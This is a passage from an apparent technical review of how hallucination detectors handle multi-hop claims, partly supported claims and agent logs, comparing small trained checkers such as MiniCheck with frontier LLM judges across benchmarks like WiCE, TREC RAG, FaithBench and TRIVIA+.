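Zhang, Belcak and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, tested models separately on four steps of detection: splitting the text into claims, finding evidence for each claim, evaluating that evidence, and locating the hallucination. Their 12,000 test cases cover summaries, answers to questions, and texts rewritten in another style. The models struggled mainly with finding evidence, and training on examples of that step substantially improved their performance on it. All the models did considerably better when they worked through the steps than when they gave a verdict in a single step.

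PROBE's result suggests why long chains could be hard, although it was not designed around them. In the Orrin example, a search using the words of the claim would probably find the trial report, since both mention Arden and 2021. The annual report contains neither term, so the detector can find it only by searching for Orrin Labs, a name it has to get from the drug register.

Small detectors also have trouble with these claims because of how they read long documents. FactCG divides a document into pieces of roughly 400 to 550 tokens, scores the claim against each piece, and keeps the highest score. If the three facts about Orrin Labs are in different pieces, no piece supports the whole claim. The detector must then either reject a true claim or accept it on partial evidence. Larger pieces would help only if all three facts fit in one.

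HoVer is a poor test of evidence selection, at least as Zheng and colleagues used it. LR, an older system in their comparison, selected 99.9% of the sentences it needed, and about 90% of its selections were relevant, which suggests that the candidates included few irrelevant sentences. Even so, only 51% of LR's verdicts were correct, so a detector can find the right evidence and still misinterpret it.

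### Splitting a linked claim

Splitting a claim into parts makes a verdict easier to understand, because a user can see which part failed and which evidence the detector used. But splitting can lose the connection between the parts. Suppose a pipeline splits the claim about Denby into "a company makes the drug tested in the 2021 Arden trial" and "a company has its headquarters in Denby". Both parts are true as long as some company is based in Denby. The error was the claim that the two companies are the same, and neither part includes that claim.

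Words such as "because" cause a similar problem. "Orrin Labs moved to Corvale because the Arden trial succeeded" can be split into two claims, that the company moved to Corvale and that the trial succeeded. Both could be true even if the company moved for cheaper rent.

AFEV tries to preserve the links by extracting one part at a time. One of the paper's examples is a claim about an ambassador for a Catalan football club. The claim identifies the club only by its training ground, and the ambassador only by an appearance in the film *Kickboxer: Retaliation*. It adds that this person won the Ballon d'Or and was FIFA World Player of the Year. AFEV proceeds as follows:

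1. It extracts the part about the training ground, retrieves evidence for it, and concludes that the club is FC Barcelona.
2. It uses that name to word the second part: an ambassador of FC Barcelona appeared in the film.
3. It uses its explanation for the second verdict to identify the ambassador, and puts the name into the part about the awards.

Zheng and colleagues present this as a success, but AFEV produced the wrong name at the third step, giving Lionel Messi instead of Ronaldinho, the footballer in the film. Both men won both awards, so the mistake doesn't change the verdict on this claim, but it would matter for a claim about something only one of them had done. A detector that passes names from one step to the next can therefore pass on a wrong one, and a test that scores only the final verdict may not reveal it.

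The measured benefit of splitting was small. AFEV's accuracy on HoVer was 78.9%, compared with 77.0% when GPT-3.5 judged the whole claim at once. Splitting the claim into all its parts in advance gave 77.7% in one of the paper's tables and 77.0% in another. With 4,000 test claims, a 2-point difference is only slightly more than chance could produce. HiSS, which also splits claims, had the lowest accuracy of the eight systems Cao and colleagues compared, and the largest drop between two and four hops.

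Splitting works best when the error is inside one part. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes HallDetect, which looks for the passage that best supports each part and the passage that most contradicts it. It searches passages of five different sizes, so it may find two connected facts together. It flags the whole response if it finds one confident contradiction. This rule suits a chain in which one stated fact is false, but it can't help if splitting has removed the false link. A pipeline could avoid this by keeping the link as a separate part, such as "the company with its headquarters in Denby makes Velotine".

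### Checking each step as a model writes it

A detector can also check a chain while another model is still writing it. In Kwon and colleagues' system, also called SAFE, one model answers a multi-hop question in steps that each state a single relation. A second model, a trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, checks each step against the supplied passages. If it finds an error, it explains the problem and suggests a correction, and the first model tries again.

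The table shows the average accuracy of five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. In the second row, each model checked its own steps.

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 85.5% | 80.8% | 63.9% | 76.7% |
| Model checks itself | 83.7% | 78.6% | 63.3% | 75.2% |
| SAFE | 90.3% | 90.8% | 75.6% | 85.6% |

SAFE helped most on MuSiQue, where an early mistake can affect more steps. When the five models checked their own work, average accuracy fell for four of them but rose by almost 8 points for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each gained about 3 points from SAFE, but Kwon and colleagues tested them on only 300 questions each, so these gains could be due to chance.

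These results are indirect evidence about detection, because they measure correct answers, not how many faulty steps the checker caught. The checker may also have supplied part of the answers. Gemma 3 12B reached 85.5% accuracy with suggestions alone and 81.9% with explanations alone. With SAFE, all five models finished between 84% and 86%, up from between 67% and 81%. The test set also suited the method, because the researchers had removed 14% of the MuSiQue questions and 3% of the HotpotQA questions after failing to trace a complete chain through the passages.

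In another experiment, Kwon and colleagues removed one needed passage from each question and trained the checker to recognise missing evidence. Three models still answered 45% of the questions correctly without the passage, presumably by remembering or guessing the missing fact. When the checker instead wrote a search query and the system retrieved three more passages, accuracy rose to 86%. For claims that take many steps to check, a detector that can report missing evidence may therefore be more useful than one that must choose between true and false.

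### Tracing an error through an agent's log

An AI agent's log is also a chain, because each step builds on earlier ones. In HaluCheck's logs, Qiu and colleagues planted an error in one turn and adjusted the later turns to fit. In an example from their instructions to the detectors, a user asks for a flight from London to Paris. The agent searches for flights to Berlin, then presents the result as a flight to Paris. The detector has to flag the log and identify the search as the first faulty turn.

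The table gives the averages for the study's fourteen models. The last column covers only the faulty logs that a model had flagged.

| Planted error | Recall | First faulty turn named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported premise in a plan | 73.3% | 45.5% |
| Wrong tool or wrong input to a tool | 82.4% | 51.4% |
| Misread tool result | 83.9% | 51.6% |

Multiplying the two columns suggests that the models flagged and correctly traced about a third of the planning errors and slightly over 40% of the others.

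Planning errors may be harder to detect because the log often contains nothing that directly contradicts them. When an agent misreads a result, such as reporting 8 for an author when the database returned 5, a detector only has to compare two numbers. In one planning error, an agent looking for an actor's science fiction film decides to search Australian productions first because the actor is Australian. The assumption is unsupported, but a reasonable person might start there too, so it may be doubtful whether some of the missed planning errors should have been labeled as errors.

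Subtlety affected how well the models traced errors more clearly than how well they detected them. In flagged logs, the models named the first faulty turn 56.0% of the time when errors were obvious, 47.2% when they were moderate and 45.4% when they were subtle. Average recall for detection stayed between about 76% and 86% at all three levels.

That recall overstates how well the models detected errors, because they also flagged many correct logs. Their accuracy averaged 68% on the English logs and 51% on the Chinese ones. Two models scored exactly 50% on the Chinese logs, the same score they would get by flagging every log in a balanced set. If half the logs were faulty and the recall figures cover both languages, the models wrongly flagged about 60% of the correct logs.

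## Claims that are only partly supported

The facts in a chain depend on each other, but a sentence can also combine facts that a detector can check separately. This one makes five assertions about the Velotine trial:

> The 2021 Velotine trial took place in Arden, enrolled 240 adults with migraine, found that taking the drug early shortened attacks by about two hours, and found no side effects.

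The report supports four of the five assertions: the year, the place, the patients and the shorter attacks. It doesn't mention side effects, and the unsupported assertion about them could lead a patient to ignore a reaction to the drug.

### How the rule decides the verdict

A detector that scores each assertion separately has to combine the scores into one verdict. Suppose it gives 1 to each of the four supported assertions and 0 to the one about side effects. If it uses the lowest score, the sentence gets 0 and fails. If it uses the average, the sentence gets 0.8 and passes at any threshold below that. Averaging also becomes more lenient as sentences get longer, since a sentence with one unsupported assertion in ten gets 0.9.

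With the lowest score, a single mistake by the detector can also fail a correct sentence. Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *WiCE*, found the lowest score too sensitive to such mistakes and used the harmonic mean instead. The harmonic mean is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so one very low score reduces it sharply. The table compares the three rules on two invented sets of scores, with a threshold of 0.5.

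| Rule | One assertion unsupported: 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.1 | All supported, one scored too low: 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 0.10, fails | 0.40, fails |
| Harmonic mean | 0.36, fails | 0.77, passes |
| Average | 0.82, passes | 0.88, passes |

Only the harmonic mean classifies both sentences correctly, but it would also misclassify the second if the detector's error were as large as 0.1.

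An AI judge that reads the whole sentence needs a rule for mixed support in its instructions. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tells a judge of clinical claims to return "contradicted" if the source contradicts even one point, whatever else it supports. If the judge can't decide between two verdicts, it must choose the one less favorable to the claim. Under these rules, the sentence about Velotine is partly supported, but changing 240 adults to 250 would make it contradicted.

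### WiCE and the middle label

Older entailment datasets usually labelled partly supported claims "neutral", along with claims that the source doesn't support at all. WiCE, a dataset by Kamoi and colleagues, gives partly supported claims their own label. It pairs sentences from Wikipedia with the web articles they cite. GPT-3.5 split each sentence into about three parts, and annotators labelled each part and marked any unsupported words. A sentence counted as partly supported unless its parts were all supported or all unsupported.

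| | Supported | Partly supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 33.0% | 54.7% | 12.3% |
| Parts of sentences | 55.8% | 18.2% | 25.9% |

These shares are not an estimate for Wikipedia as a whole, because the researchers removed a sentence if a small entailment model had accepted all of its parts. The second row shows that splitting a sentence into parts can still leave some of them only partly supported. For example, the part "240 adults with migraine" would be only partly supported if the source mentioned the adults but not their illness.

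WiCE does not report results for each label, because Kamoi and colleagues scored detectors only on whether they separated supported claims from all others. The next table shows the detectors' accuracy on 100 sentences and 100 parts of sentences when they were given the relevant evidence.

| Detector | Whole sentences | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 73% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 77% | 92% |
| T5-3B, a small model trained on WiCE | 88% | 89% |
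| Humans, on a different sample | 92% | 94% |

By a rough calculation from the published accuracy and F1 scores, GPT-3.5 wrongly accepted about 86% of the sentences that lacked full support, and GPT-4 wrongly accepted between 12% and 24%. Most of these sentences were probably partly supported, judging by the shares in the first table. GPT-4 could answer "partially supported", but the scoring treated that answer as "not supported", so the results don't show how well it recognised partly supported sentences.

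Checking the parts of a claim separately helped some detectors. When T5-3B had trained only on WiCE, splitting sentences and combining the scores by harmonic mean raised its AUROC from 0.82 to 0.88. A better-trained version improved only from 0.88 to 0.90, which could be due to chance. In an example from *CREDENCE* (2026), two claims state that a gene variant has three effects on nerve cells, and differ only in whether it is "delaying" or "causing" the cells' degeneration. The detector accepted both claims when it checked them whole. After splitting, it rejected the part about degeneration in the claim labelled false. Splitting is less safe when the parts depend on each other, as in the claim about the headquarters of Velotine's maker.

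### What merging the labels hides

Some newer tests keep all three labels. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with trained human assessors in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*. TREC is a long-running series of evaluations of search systems. GPT-4o and the assessors judged answers with citations from 45 AI systems, deciding whether a cited passage gave a sentence full, partial or no support. The table covers 6,742 sentence-passage pairs that the assessors labelled without seeing GPT-4o's verdict. Each figure is a share of all pairs, and four of the nine are calculated from the published totals.

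| Assessor's label | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 30.4% | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| Partial | 9.8% | 11.9% | 2.8% |
| None | 5.9% | 15.1% | 13.7% |

GPT-4o agreed with the assessors on 56% of pairs. In more than four-fifths of the disagreements, either GPT-4o or the assessor had chosen "partial". But if the assessors' labels are taken as correct, GPT-4o was least accurate on unsupported sentences. It matched about three-quarters of the "full" labels, half of the "partial" labels and two-fifths of the "none" labels. It most often disagreed by choosing "partial" where the assessor had chosen "none".

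Merging the labels hides much of this. If "partial" and "none" become one label, agreement rises to 74%, partly because two labels are easier to match by chance than three. The merging rule also changes how well supported the answers appear to be:

| Partial support counts as | Support according to assessors | Support according to GPT-4o | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 41% | 46% | 5 points |
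| Half support | 53% | 64% | 11 points |
| Full support | 65% | 82% | 17 points |

WiCE's scoring uses the first rule, TREC uses the second, and *InsightRAG* (2026) uses the third to check citations in AI-written surveys of research. GPT-4o chose "partial" far more often than the assessors did and "none" about half as often, so the top row alone could make it seem nearly as strict as they were.

An automated judge can rank systems much as human assessors do and still disagree with them on many individual cases. In the 2024 evaluation, GPT-4o's rankings were similar to the assessors', though it disagreed with them on 44% of individual pairs. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) used the same three labels with a newer judge, GPT-OSS 120B, and also found that it ranked systems much as human assessors did. They don't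 give its accuracy for each label.

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) tested newer models and does report accuracy on the partly supported label. Zhang gave LLM judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer. Each partly supported candidate contained only the first half of the expected short answer. The table shows how often the judges labelled these candidates correctly on one set of 200 questions.

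| What the judge did | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the candidate into claims | 55.5% | 16.0% | 12.5% |
| Judged the candidate as a whole | 70.0% | 46.5% | 45.5% |
| Split both texts | 80.0% | 61.0% | 52.0% |
| Split the reference into claims | 95.0% | 87.0% | 74.5% |

"Partly supported" has a different meaning here, because everything in a candidate could be true and backed by the reference, with an omission as its only fault. A judge that splits only the candidate can easily miss that omission. The table therefore provides little evidence about sentences with an unsupported addition, such as the one about side effects.

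Even the correct label for these candidates was debatable. Zhang relabelled a sample of 60 answers from three sets by hand and changed nine of the ten partly supported candidates from this set to "supported". One of the nine gave the date when the states ratified the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution, while the reference also covered its earlier passage. On the whole sample, splitting the reference was the best of three methods with the original labels but the worst with the new ones. The methods differed by only a few answers and one person did the relabelling, but the reversal happened with all three judges.

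### The errors that PrefixNLI's checker missed

The sentence about Velotine contains one unsupported assertion that is clearly separate from the rest. In other sentences, the unsupported part is a slight difference in meaning. In *PrefixNLI*, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) examined such errors while building a small checker that checks a sentence as another model writes it. The checker classifies each prefix, meaning the sentence up to a given word, as supported if some sensible ending would make the whole text supported.

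The researchers trained a first version on summaries in which GPT-4 had marked the hallucinations, then examined its mistakes on texts from RAGTruth. They found three recurring kinds of missed error:

- Inferences that the source never states.
- Slight changes to factual details.
- General statements with too little backing in the source.

In one example, a news report describes three women arrested in one week on terror charges. The FBI charged one of them, Keonna Thomas, with trying to travel abroad to join ISIS. Prosecutors accused the other two of planning to build a bomb in the United States. The faulty summary wrongly extends the charge of attempting to join ISIS to all three. Most of its details are in the source, including the number of women, Thomas's name and city, and the charge against her.

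To train the checker on such cases, Harary and colleagues had an OpenAI model write summaries with subtle errors. They asked it for a plausible inference, a wrong minor detail, an unsupported emotional or symbolic interpretation, or several facts merged into an inaccurate generalisation. One summary gave New Zealand's parliament 170 members instead of 120. The table shows F1 for detecting unsupported prefixes before and after the researchers added these summaries to the training data.

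| Test set | Without subtle examples | With subtle examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prefixes from SummEdits | 77.5 | 78.1 |
| Prefixes from RAGTruth | 44.7 | 47.6 |

The gain on SummEdits is within the margin of error. The gain on RAGTruth is larger, but its published margin of 0.1 points is probably too small, because the roughly 210,000 prefixes come from only 880 documents and many overlap. The study also doesn't break the gain down by type of error or compare it with the gain from adding the same number of ordinary examples. The study is therefore only modest evidence that training on subtle cases improves accuracy on them.

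The researchers then read 60 mistakes by the final checker on RAGTruth prefixes, half of them missed errors and half false alarms.

| Main cause | Missed errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mistake on a clear case | 16 | 6 |
| Misled by similar or different wording | 10 | 4 |
| Failed to make a valid inference | – | 13 |
| Prefix too short to judge | 1 | 4 |
| Depends on outside knowledge | 1 | 1 |
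| Wrong human label | 2 | 2 |

The first version of the checker accepted inferences that the source did not support. In the final version, the most common false alarm was rejecting a supported inference. Training on invented inferences may have made the checker too likely to reject inferences in general, but the study doesn't test this.

### Mistakes and real differences

Most of the 60 cases are mistakes by the detector. People mislabeled four others, and two depend on outside knowledge, so the correct label depends on how much a reader may assume. A test should try to separate these causes, because better detectors would reduce only the detector's mistakes.

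Some partly supported claims can be judged by clearly defining a term. In one of PrefixNLI's examples, a man enlisted in the US Army, but his enlistment ended before basic training began. The summary calls him "a US Army veteran". PrefixNLI's final checker flagged this claim, while MiniCheck and an earlier version of the checker trained on whole sentences accepted it. A veteran is someone who has served, so accepting the claim was a mistake.

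One case in the TREC study is harder to settle. A passage about Taylor Swift reports that she was inexperienced when a relationship ended and is "way less naive" now. An AI-written answer adds that, as she matured, she became "less naive and more discerning in her romantic choices". The assessor chose "no support", which looks like a mistake because the passage plainly supports "less naive". GPT-4o chose "partial support". It is less clear whether "more discerning" needs its own evidence. One careful reader could infer it from her being less naive and choose "full support", while another could object that the passage does not mention her later choices.

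Inferences like this are common. In a sample of 50 WiCE sentences with full or partial support, Kamoi and colleagues found that 68% required some inference. One of these sentences describes two fighters meeting "again" in a title "rematch". The evidence printed with it shows that both took part in the same televised competition, but not that they fought each other there.

Thakur and colleagues had another person label 537 of the pairs on which GPT-4o and the original assessors disagreed, from scratch, to find out who was right. Among pairs the original assessor had labeled without seeing GPT-4o's label, the new judge agreed with GPT-4o on 51% and with the assessor on 31%. This suggests that many of GPT-4o's apparent errors were not errors. But the new judge chose "full support" for half of all the disputed pairs, while GPT-4o chose "partial" for about half and the original assessors chose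 "none" for 47%. The three seem to have applied different standards for support, and one extra person can't establish which standard is right.

Detectors can also disagree about whether a claim is supported. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) checked 2,000 claims written by Reddit's AI search tool. MiniCheck flagged 28.8% as unsupported, an AI judge flagged 11.0%, and both flagged the same 8.7%. Without human labels, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from MiniCheck's false alarms, errors the judge missed, or different standards of support.

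One good way to treat borderline claims in a test is to give them a middle label when annotators can point to a specific unsupported part. This label should be separate from the one for valid inferences. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes a scheme that separates them. "Inferential support" covers a claim that follows from the source through an explicit legal inference. "Partial support" covers a claim that goes further than the source, such as a deadline stated for all cases when the cited rule covers only ordinary ones.

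When annotators disagree only about whether an inference is fair, a test should keep several annotators' votes. Suppose three of five annotators label the "more discerning" sentence "supported" and two label it "partly supported". A detector could score 0.6 for answering "supported", 0.4 for "partly supported" and 0 for "unsupported". If a fifth of the claims in a tier had this split and annotators agreed on the rest, the highest possible average score would be 0.92 (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6), so a detector that scored 0.90 would have little room to improve.

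WiCE collected five votes per claim in its test data but combined them into a single label. When the votes were too divided, it dropped the whole sentence as too subjective, which removed 12.5% of the sentences in the development set. Dropping these sentences makes the remaining labels more reliable but removes many of the borderline cases that a study of subtle errors would need.

### Whether a smaller unsupported part is harder to detect

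Detectors probably miss an unsupported part more often when it makes up less of the claim. Thakur and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o sometimes overlooked information at the end of a sentence and chose "full support". But none of these studies varies the unsupported share directly, so there is no good evidence that accuracy declines steadily as that share shrinks. The closest results come from tests that altered a word, a sentence or a paragraph. Son and colleagues' judges missed almost all the single-word errors, but Hossain and colleagues found no consistent trend.

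Recall also depends on how a detector combines the scores of a sentence's assertions. Suppose a detector correctly scores every supported assertion 1 and every unsupported one 0. If it flags a sentence whenever the lowest score is 0, it will catch one unsupported assertion among two, five or ten. If it flags a sentence only when the average score is below 0.75, it will catch one unsupported assertion in three but miss one in five. Its recall would drop abruptly from 100% to zero when the share of unsupported assertions falls to 25%.

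A direct test could change the source and leave the claim alone. *GroundedGEO* (2026) did this to study how AI search ranks pages, removing the evidence for 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the supported claims while keeping the text the same. To test hallucination detection, a researcher could start with a source that supports all five assertions about Velotine, including the one about side effects, then remove the evidence for one assertion at a time and replace it with irrelevant sentences of the same length. The assertion that loses its support first should vary between copies of the source, because some assertions are easier to check than others.

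This series would change the number of unsupported assertions along with their share. A second series could place one unsupported assertion in sentences with two, five or ten assertions in total. For comparison, each sentence would also need a version of the source that supports all of it. Comparing one unsupported assertion in five with two in ten would show whether the number matters when the share is the same. In both series, the detector should also identify the unsupported assertions.

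## How specialised detectors and frontier models differ

At 2024 prices, a small trained detector could check 13,000 claims for the cost of about 30 calls to GPT-4. It is harder to establish whether it catches the same subtle errors, because few studies compare small detectors with frontier models of the same date on the same texts and evidence.

### How a small detector is trained

Instead of labelling real errors, the developers of MiniCheck generated their own. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes two methods. One starts from a claim that a person wrote:

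1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the fact only in combination.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all these sentences. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another document that leaves out one sentence. If a check confirms that the rest doesn't support the fact, this document becomes an example of missing support.
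5. The developers recombine the facts into shorter claims, so that the same claim has support in some documents and not in others.

Suppose one fact is that the Velotine trial took place in Arden. GPT-4 might write "The trial took place at St Anne's Hospital" and "St Anne's Hospital is in Arden". Without the second sentence, the document still covers the right trial and hospital, but it doesn't support the claim.

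The other method starts from real documents. GPT-4 summarises part of a document, the developers remove one sentence at a time from that part, and GPT-4 judges which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports.

The two methods produced about 14,000 examples. The best version of MiniCheck, which has 770 million parameters, also learned from 21,000 examples in ANLI, an older entailment dataset.

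The synthetic training examples favour one kind of error, where the document lacks information needed to support the claim. Neither method deliberately inserts wrong names or numbers, so MiniCheck probably learned about contradictions mostly from ANLI. The synthetic documents also average fewer than 200 words, and each claim is checked against a single document. Lei and colleagues found when they built FactCG that most of these claims need only one hop of reasoning.

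The developers tested MiniCheck on LLM-AggreFact, which combined ten datasets at the time. The table gives balanced accuracy on all ten and separately on two of them, WiCE and ClaimVerify. WiCE consists mostly of partly supported claims, and ClaimVerify contains sentences from AI search engines.

| Detector | All ten | WiCE | ClaimVerify | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | 80.4% | 67.6% | $107 |
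| Claude 3 Opus | 74.1% | 75.0% | 69.3% | $165 |
| MiniCheck, best version | 74.7% | 72.2% | 74.6% | $0.24 |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | 66.0% | 69.6% | $0.20 |

This is one of the fairer comparisons because all the detectors received the same claims and documents, nobody tuned a threshold for each dataset, and the large models were current in early 2024. MiniCheck and GPT-4 nearly tied on average, but on some datasets they differed by 7 or 8 points, in opposite directions. GPT-4 did better on WiCE, so MiniCheck may have been weaker on partly supported claims. The test doesn't grade errors by subtlety, so it can't show which model detects subtle errors better.

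### Training errors and natural errors

A specialised detector can look far better than a frontier model when its training and test data came from the same process. *InFi-Check*, from January 2026, used GPT-4o and other models to insert six types of error into claims about news and encyclopedia articles, then trained two small models on the results. The table shows how often each detector named the right type of error, or correctly reported no error, on 519 new claims from the same process.

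| Planted error | Claims | GPT-4o | o3 | GPT-5 | Trained Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong action or relation | 85 | 80% | 80% | 64% | 95% |
| Wrong person or thing | 21 | 76% | 62% | 57% | 90% |
| Wrong circumstance | 29 | 45% | 59% | 62% | 79% |
| Wrong reference | 64 | 50% | 44% | 42% | 95% |
| Reversed logical link | 30 | 3% | 0% | 17% | 87% |
| Added information | 38 | 84% | 82% | 61% | 100% |
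| No error | 252 | 85% | 80% | 41% | 89% |

The comparison is unfair to the general models because the trained model was trained on thousands of examples labelled by the same rules, while the others had only a prompt. A judge that detected a reversed cause but labelled it a wrong relation would get no credit, which may explain the scores near zero. Most of the lead disappeared on FRANK, an older set of summaries with human labels, which the researchers reduced to yes or no. The other trained model, a version of Qwen, scored 77.2% on this test, and GPT-5 scored 76.5%.

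Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, tested the same question with natural errors. They built TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers that three language models wrote from supplied sources. Annotators labelled every sentence, and up to six people judged each answer. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the training data from each of three test sets and compared it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was given only a carefully written prompt.

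| Test set | Origin of the errors | F1, fine-tuned Mistral | F1, Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | GPT-3.5 wrote them on request | 0.996 | 0.825 |
| RAGTruth | Natural | 0.671 | 0.617 |
| TRIVIA+ | Natural | 0.663 | 0.694 |

The fine-tuned model was almost perfect at detecting errors that another model had written on request, but not natural errors. When Chen and colleagues plotted numerical representations of the answers, HaluEval's false answers were separate from the true ones, while the natural errors in the other two sets were mixed in with the correct answers. The fine-tuned model could therefore have learned to recognise errors written on request without learning to compare an answer with its source.

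On TRIVIA+, both detectors wrongly flagged about 30% of correct answers, a rate inferred from their precision and recall. Claude caught 82% of the faulty answers and the fine-tuned model caught 77%. Both had the same items and evidence, but the fine-tuned model had the advantages of training on similar data and a threshold chosen to maximise its F1. However, its base model, Mistral 7B, was already small and ageing, so a newer one might match Claude. The researchers selected questions on which a model's answer shared few words with the reference answer. This may have excluded some subtle errors, although detection varied little with the amount of overlap.

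Qiu and colleagues found a similar limit when they fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on HaluCheck's planted errors. The models improved on new HaluCheck items and on Chinese texts from another dataset, but got worse on English texts and agent logs from other sources. Belikova and Rykov describe this as a general trade-off, in which more labelled training data often makes a detector more accurate on similar texts but less able to generalise to different ones.

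### Summaries that divide detectors

To find harder natural errors for *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran five detectors (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three trained models) on summaries by ten language models. They kept source passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. Annotators, most of them specialists in the field, labelled the final 750 summaries.

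The best balanced accuracy in the final version was 62.3%. In the first version, which Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) released with 660 summaries, GPT-4 Turbo scored highest, at 57.7%. The final version tested more detectors, so the rise doesn't mean that detection improved.

Testing detectors on summaries chosen because the detectors disagree about them lowers their scores, even if the detectors are good. When two detectors disagree about a summary, exactly one of them is right, so their average accuracy on such summaries is always 50%. With five detectors that are each 90% accurate and make independent mistakes, average accuracy falls to 76% on the summaries where they don't all agree.

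Detectors outside the group of five lose accuracy too, because the selection removes easy items. Suppose every detector judges the same 60 of 100 summaries correctly, and each judges 60% of the other 40 correctly. Each detector's accuracy is 84% on the full set and 60% on the harder 40. A detector that scores near 50% on FaithBench may therefore still be useful on ordinary summaries. The selection also removes most of the errors that all five detectors missed, which may include the subtlest ones.

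The scores also don't show how differently the systems behave. Bao and colleagues report balanced accuracy and the average of two F1 scores, one for faulty summaries and one for correct ones. Since about two-thirds of the summaries were faulty, we can estimate recall and false-alarm rates from these scores.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Implied recall | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
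| RAGAS pipeline with GPT-4o | 62.3% | 47% | 22% |
| o1-mini as judge | 61.2% | 26% | 4% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 56.2% | 16% | 4% |
| MiniCheck, DeBERTa version | 55.2% | 70% | 60% |

GPT-4o and MiniCheck differ by one point in balanced accuracy, which is well within the margin of error. But GPT-4o passed almost all the summaries as accurate, while MiniCheck flagged most of them. MiniCheck therefore suits a user who wants to miss as few errors as possible, and GPT-4o suits one who needs to avoid false alarms.

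Some of MiniCheck's false alarms may not be mistakes. Bao and colleagues counted a summary as correct if its only unsupported details were true or sensible additions that a reader would accept. About three in ten of the "correct" summaries contain such a detail, and a checker that strictly requires support from the source would flag them. The comparison is also slightly unfair to GPT-4o because GPT-4o, unlike MiniCheck, helped select the items.

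### Short and long sources

In TRIVIA+, the fine-tuned model's F1 fell more than Claude's when sources were long. With sources under 1,000 characters, the fine-tuned model scored 0.725 and Claude 0.712. With sources over 5,000 characters, the fine-tuned model scored 0.504 and Claude 0.621. Claude's overall lead therefore came mainly from long sources. F1 also depends on the proportion of faulty answers, which may differ between the length groups, but both detectors judged the same answers, so this would not explain why the gap between them widened so much.

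In *HalluMix*, Emery, Goitia and colleagues (2025) got almost the opposite result with 6,500 examples from existing datasets. The most accurate detector overall, at 82.1%, was an AI judge made by their company, Quotient AI. Two trained models, Patronus Lynx and a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, followed at 80.8%. The table shows accuracy on four of those datasets, with short texts first.

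| Detector | How it reads | SNLI (hard) | DROP | Medical summaries | Government reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotient's AI judge | By sentence | 86% | 81% | 63% | 60% |
| MiniCheck 7B | By sentence | 92% | 77% | 58% | 51% |
| Patronus Lynx 8B | Whole text | 69% | 88% | 91% | 94% |
| Vectara HHEM-2.1 | Whole text | 79% | 48% | 89% | 92% |

On long summaries, how a detector read the text mattered more than whether it was a judge or a small trained model. The two detectors that checked each sentence separately caught nearly all the faulty summaries but also flagged many correct ones. A sentence that starts with "They" may be impossible to verify alone. These detectors also reject a whole summary if they reject any sentence, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of sentences.

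HalluMix provides little evidence about subtle errors in long texts. Its faulty summaries describe unrelated documents, so their errors are gross. The researchers also added ten irrelevant passages to the correct examples but not to the faulty ones, which could cause false alarms without making errors harder to find. The source documents for its summaries average only 439 tokens, much shorter than those in the longest TRIVIA+ group. TRIVIA+ provides better evidence about finding natural errors in long sources.

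The DROP examples in HalluMix come closest to subtle errors, since the false answer is another name, number or date from the same passage. Lynx did best on them, and HHEM did no better than guessing. Emery and colleagues suspect that some detectors had trained on datasets included in HalluMix, so Lynx's lead may partly reflect having seen the data before.

### What a model already knows

In closed-book checking, factual knowledge can matter more than careful reading. Scores on HaluCheck's English passages varied widely. Because "uncertain" earned half a point, the last column shows accuracy only on passages where the model gave a verdict.

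| Model | Score | Answered "uncertain" | Accuracy of its verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 17% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5% | 1% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 16% | 75% |
| GPT-5 mini | 65.3% | 56% | 84% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.5% | 16% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.8% | 2% | 55% |

GPT-5 mini scores lower than GPT-5.4, but its verdicts were more accurate. It gave no verdict on more than half of the passages, presumably those hardest for it, so the two models' verdicts cover different passages. The last two columns may be more useful than the score to a user who can send uncertain cases to a person.

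Two results suggest that knowledge accounts for much of the spread in scores. On the English agent logs, where the evidence is in the log itself, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 72.3%, GPT-5.4 72.4% and Llama 3.3 70B 70.6%. The 21-point gap between Gemini and Llama shrank to less than two points. Qiu and colleagues also had the models describe people and things in Chinese, and those that wrote more accurate descriptions tended to be better at locating errors in the Chinese passages, with a correlation of 0.83. The ranking covers general models from 2024 to 2026 and no specialised detector, so it doesn't compare the two families. Newer models have also overtaken its top models.

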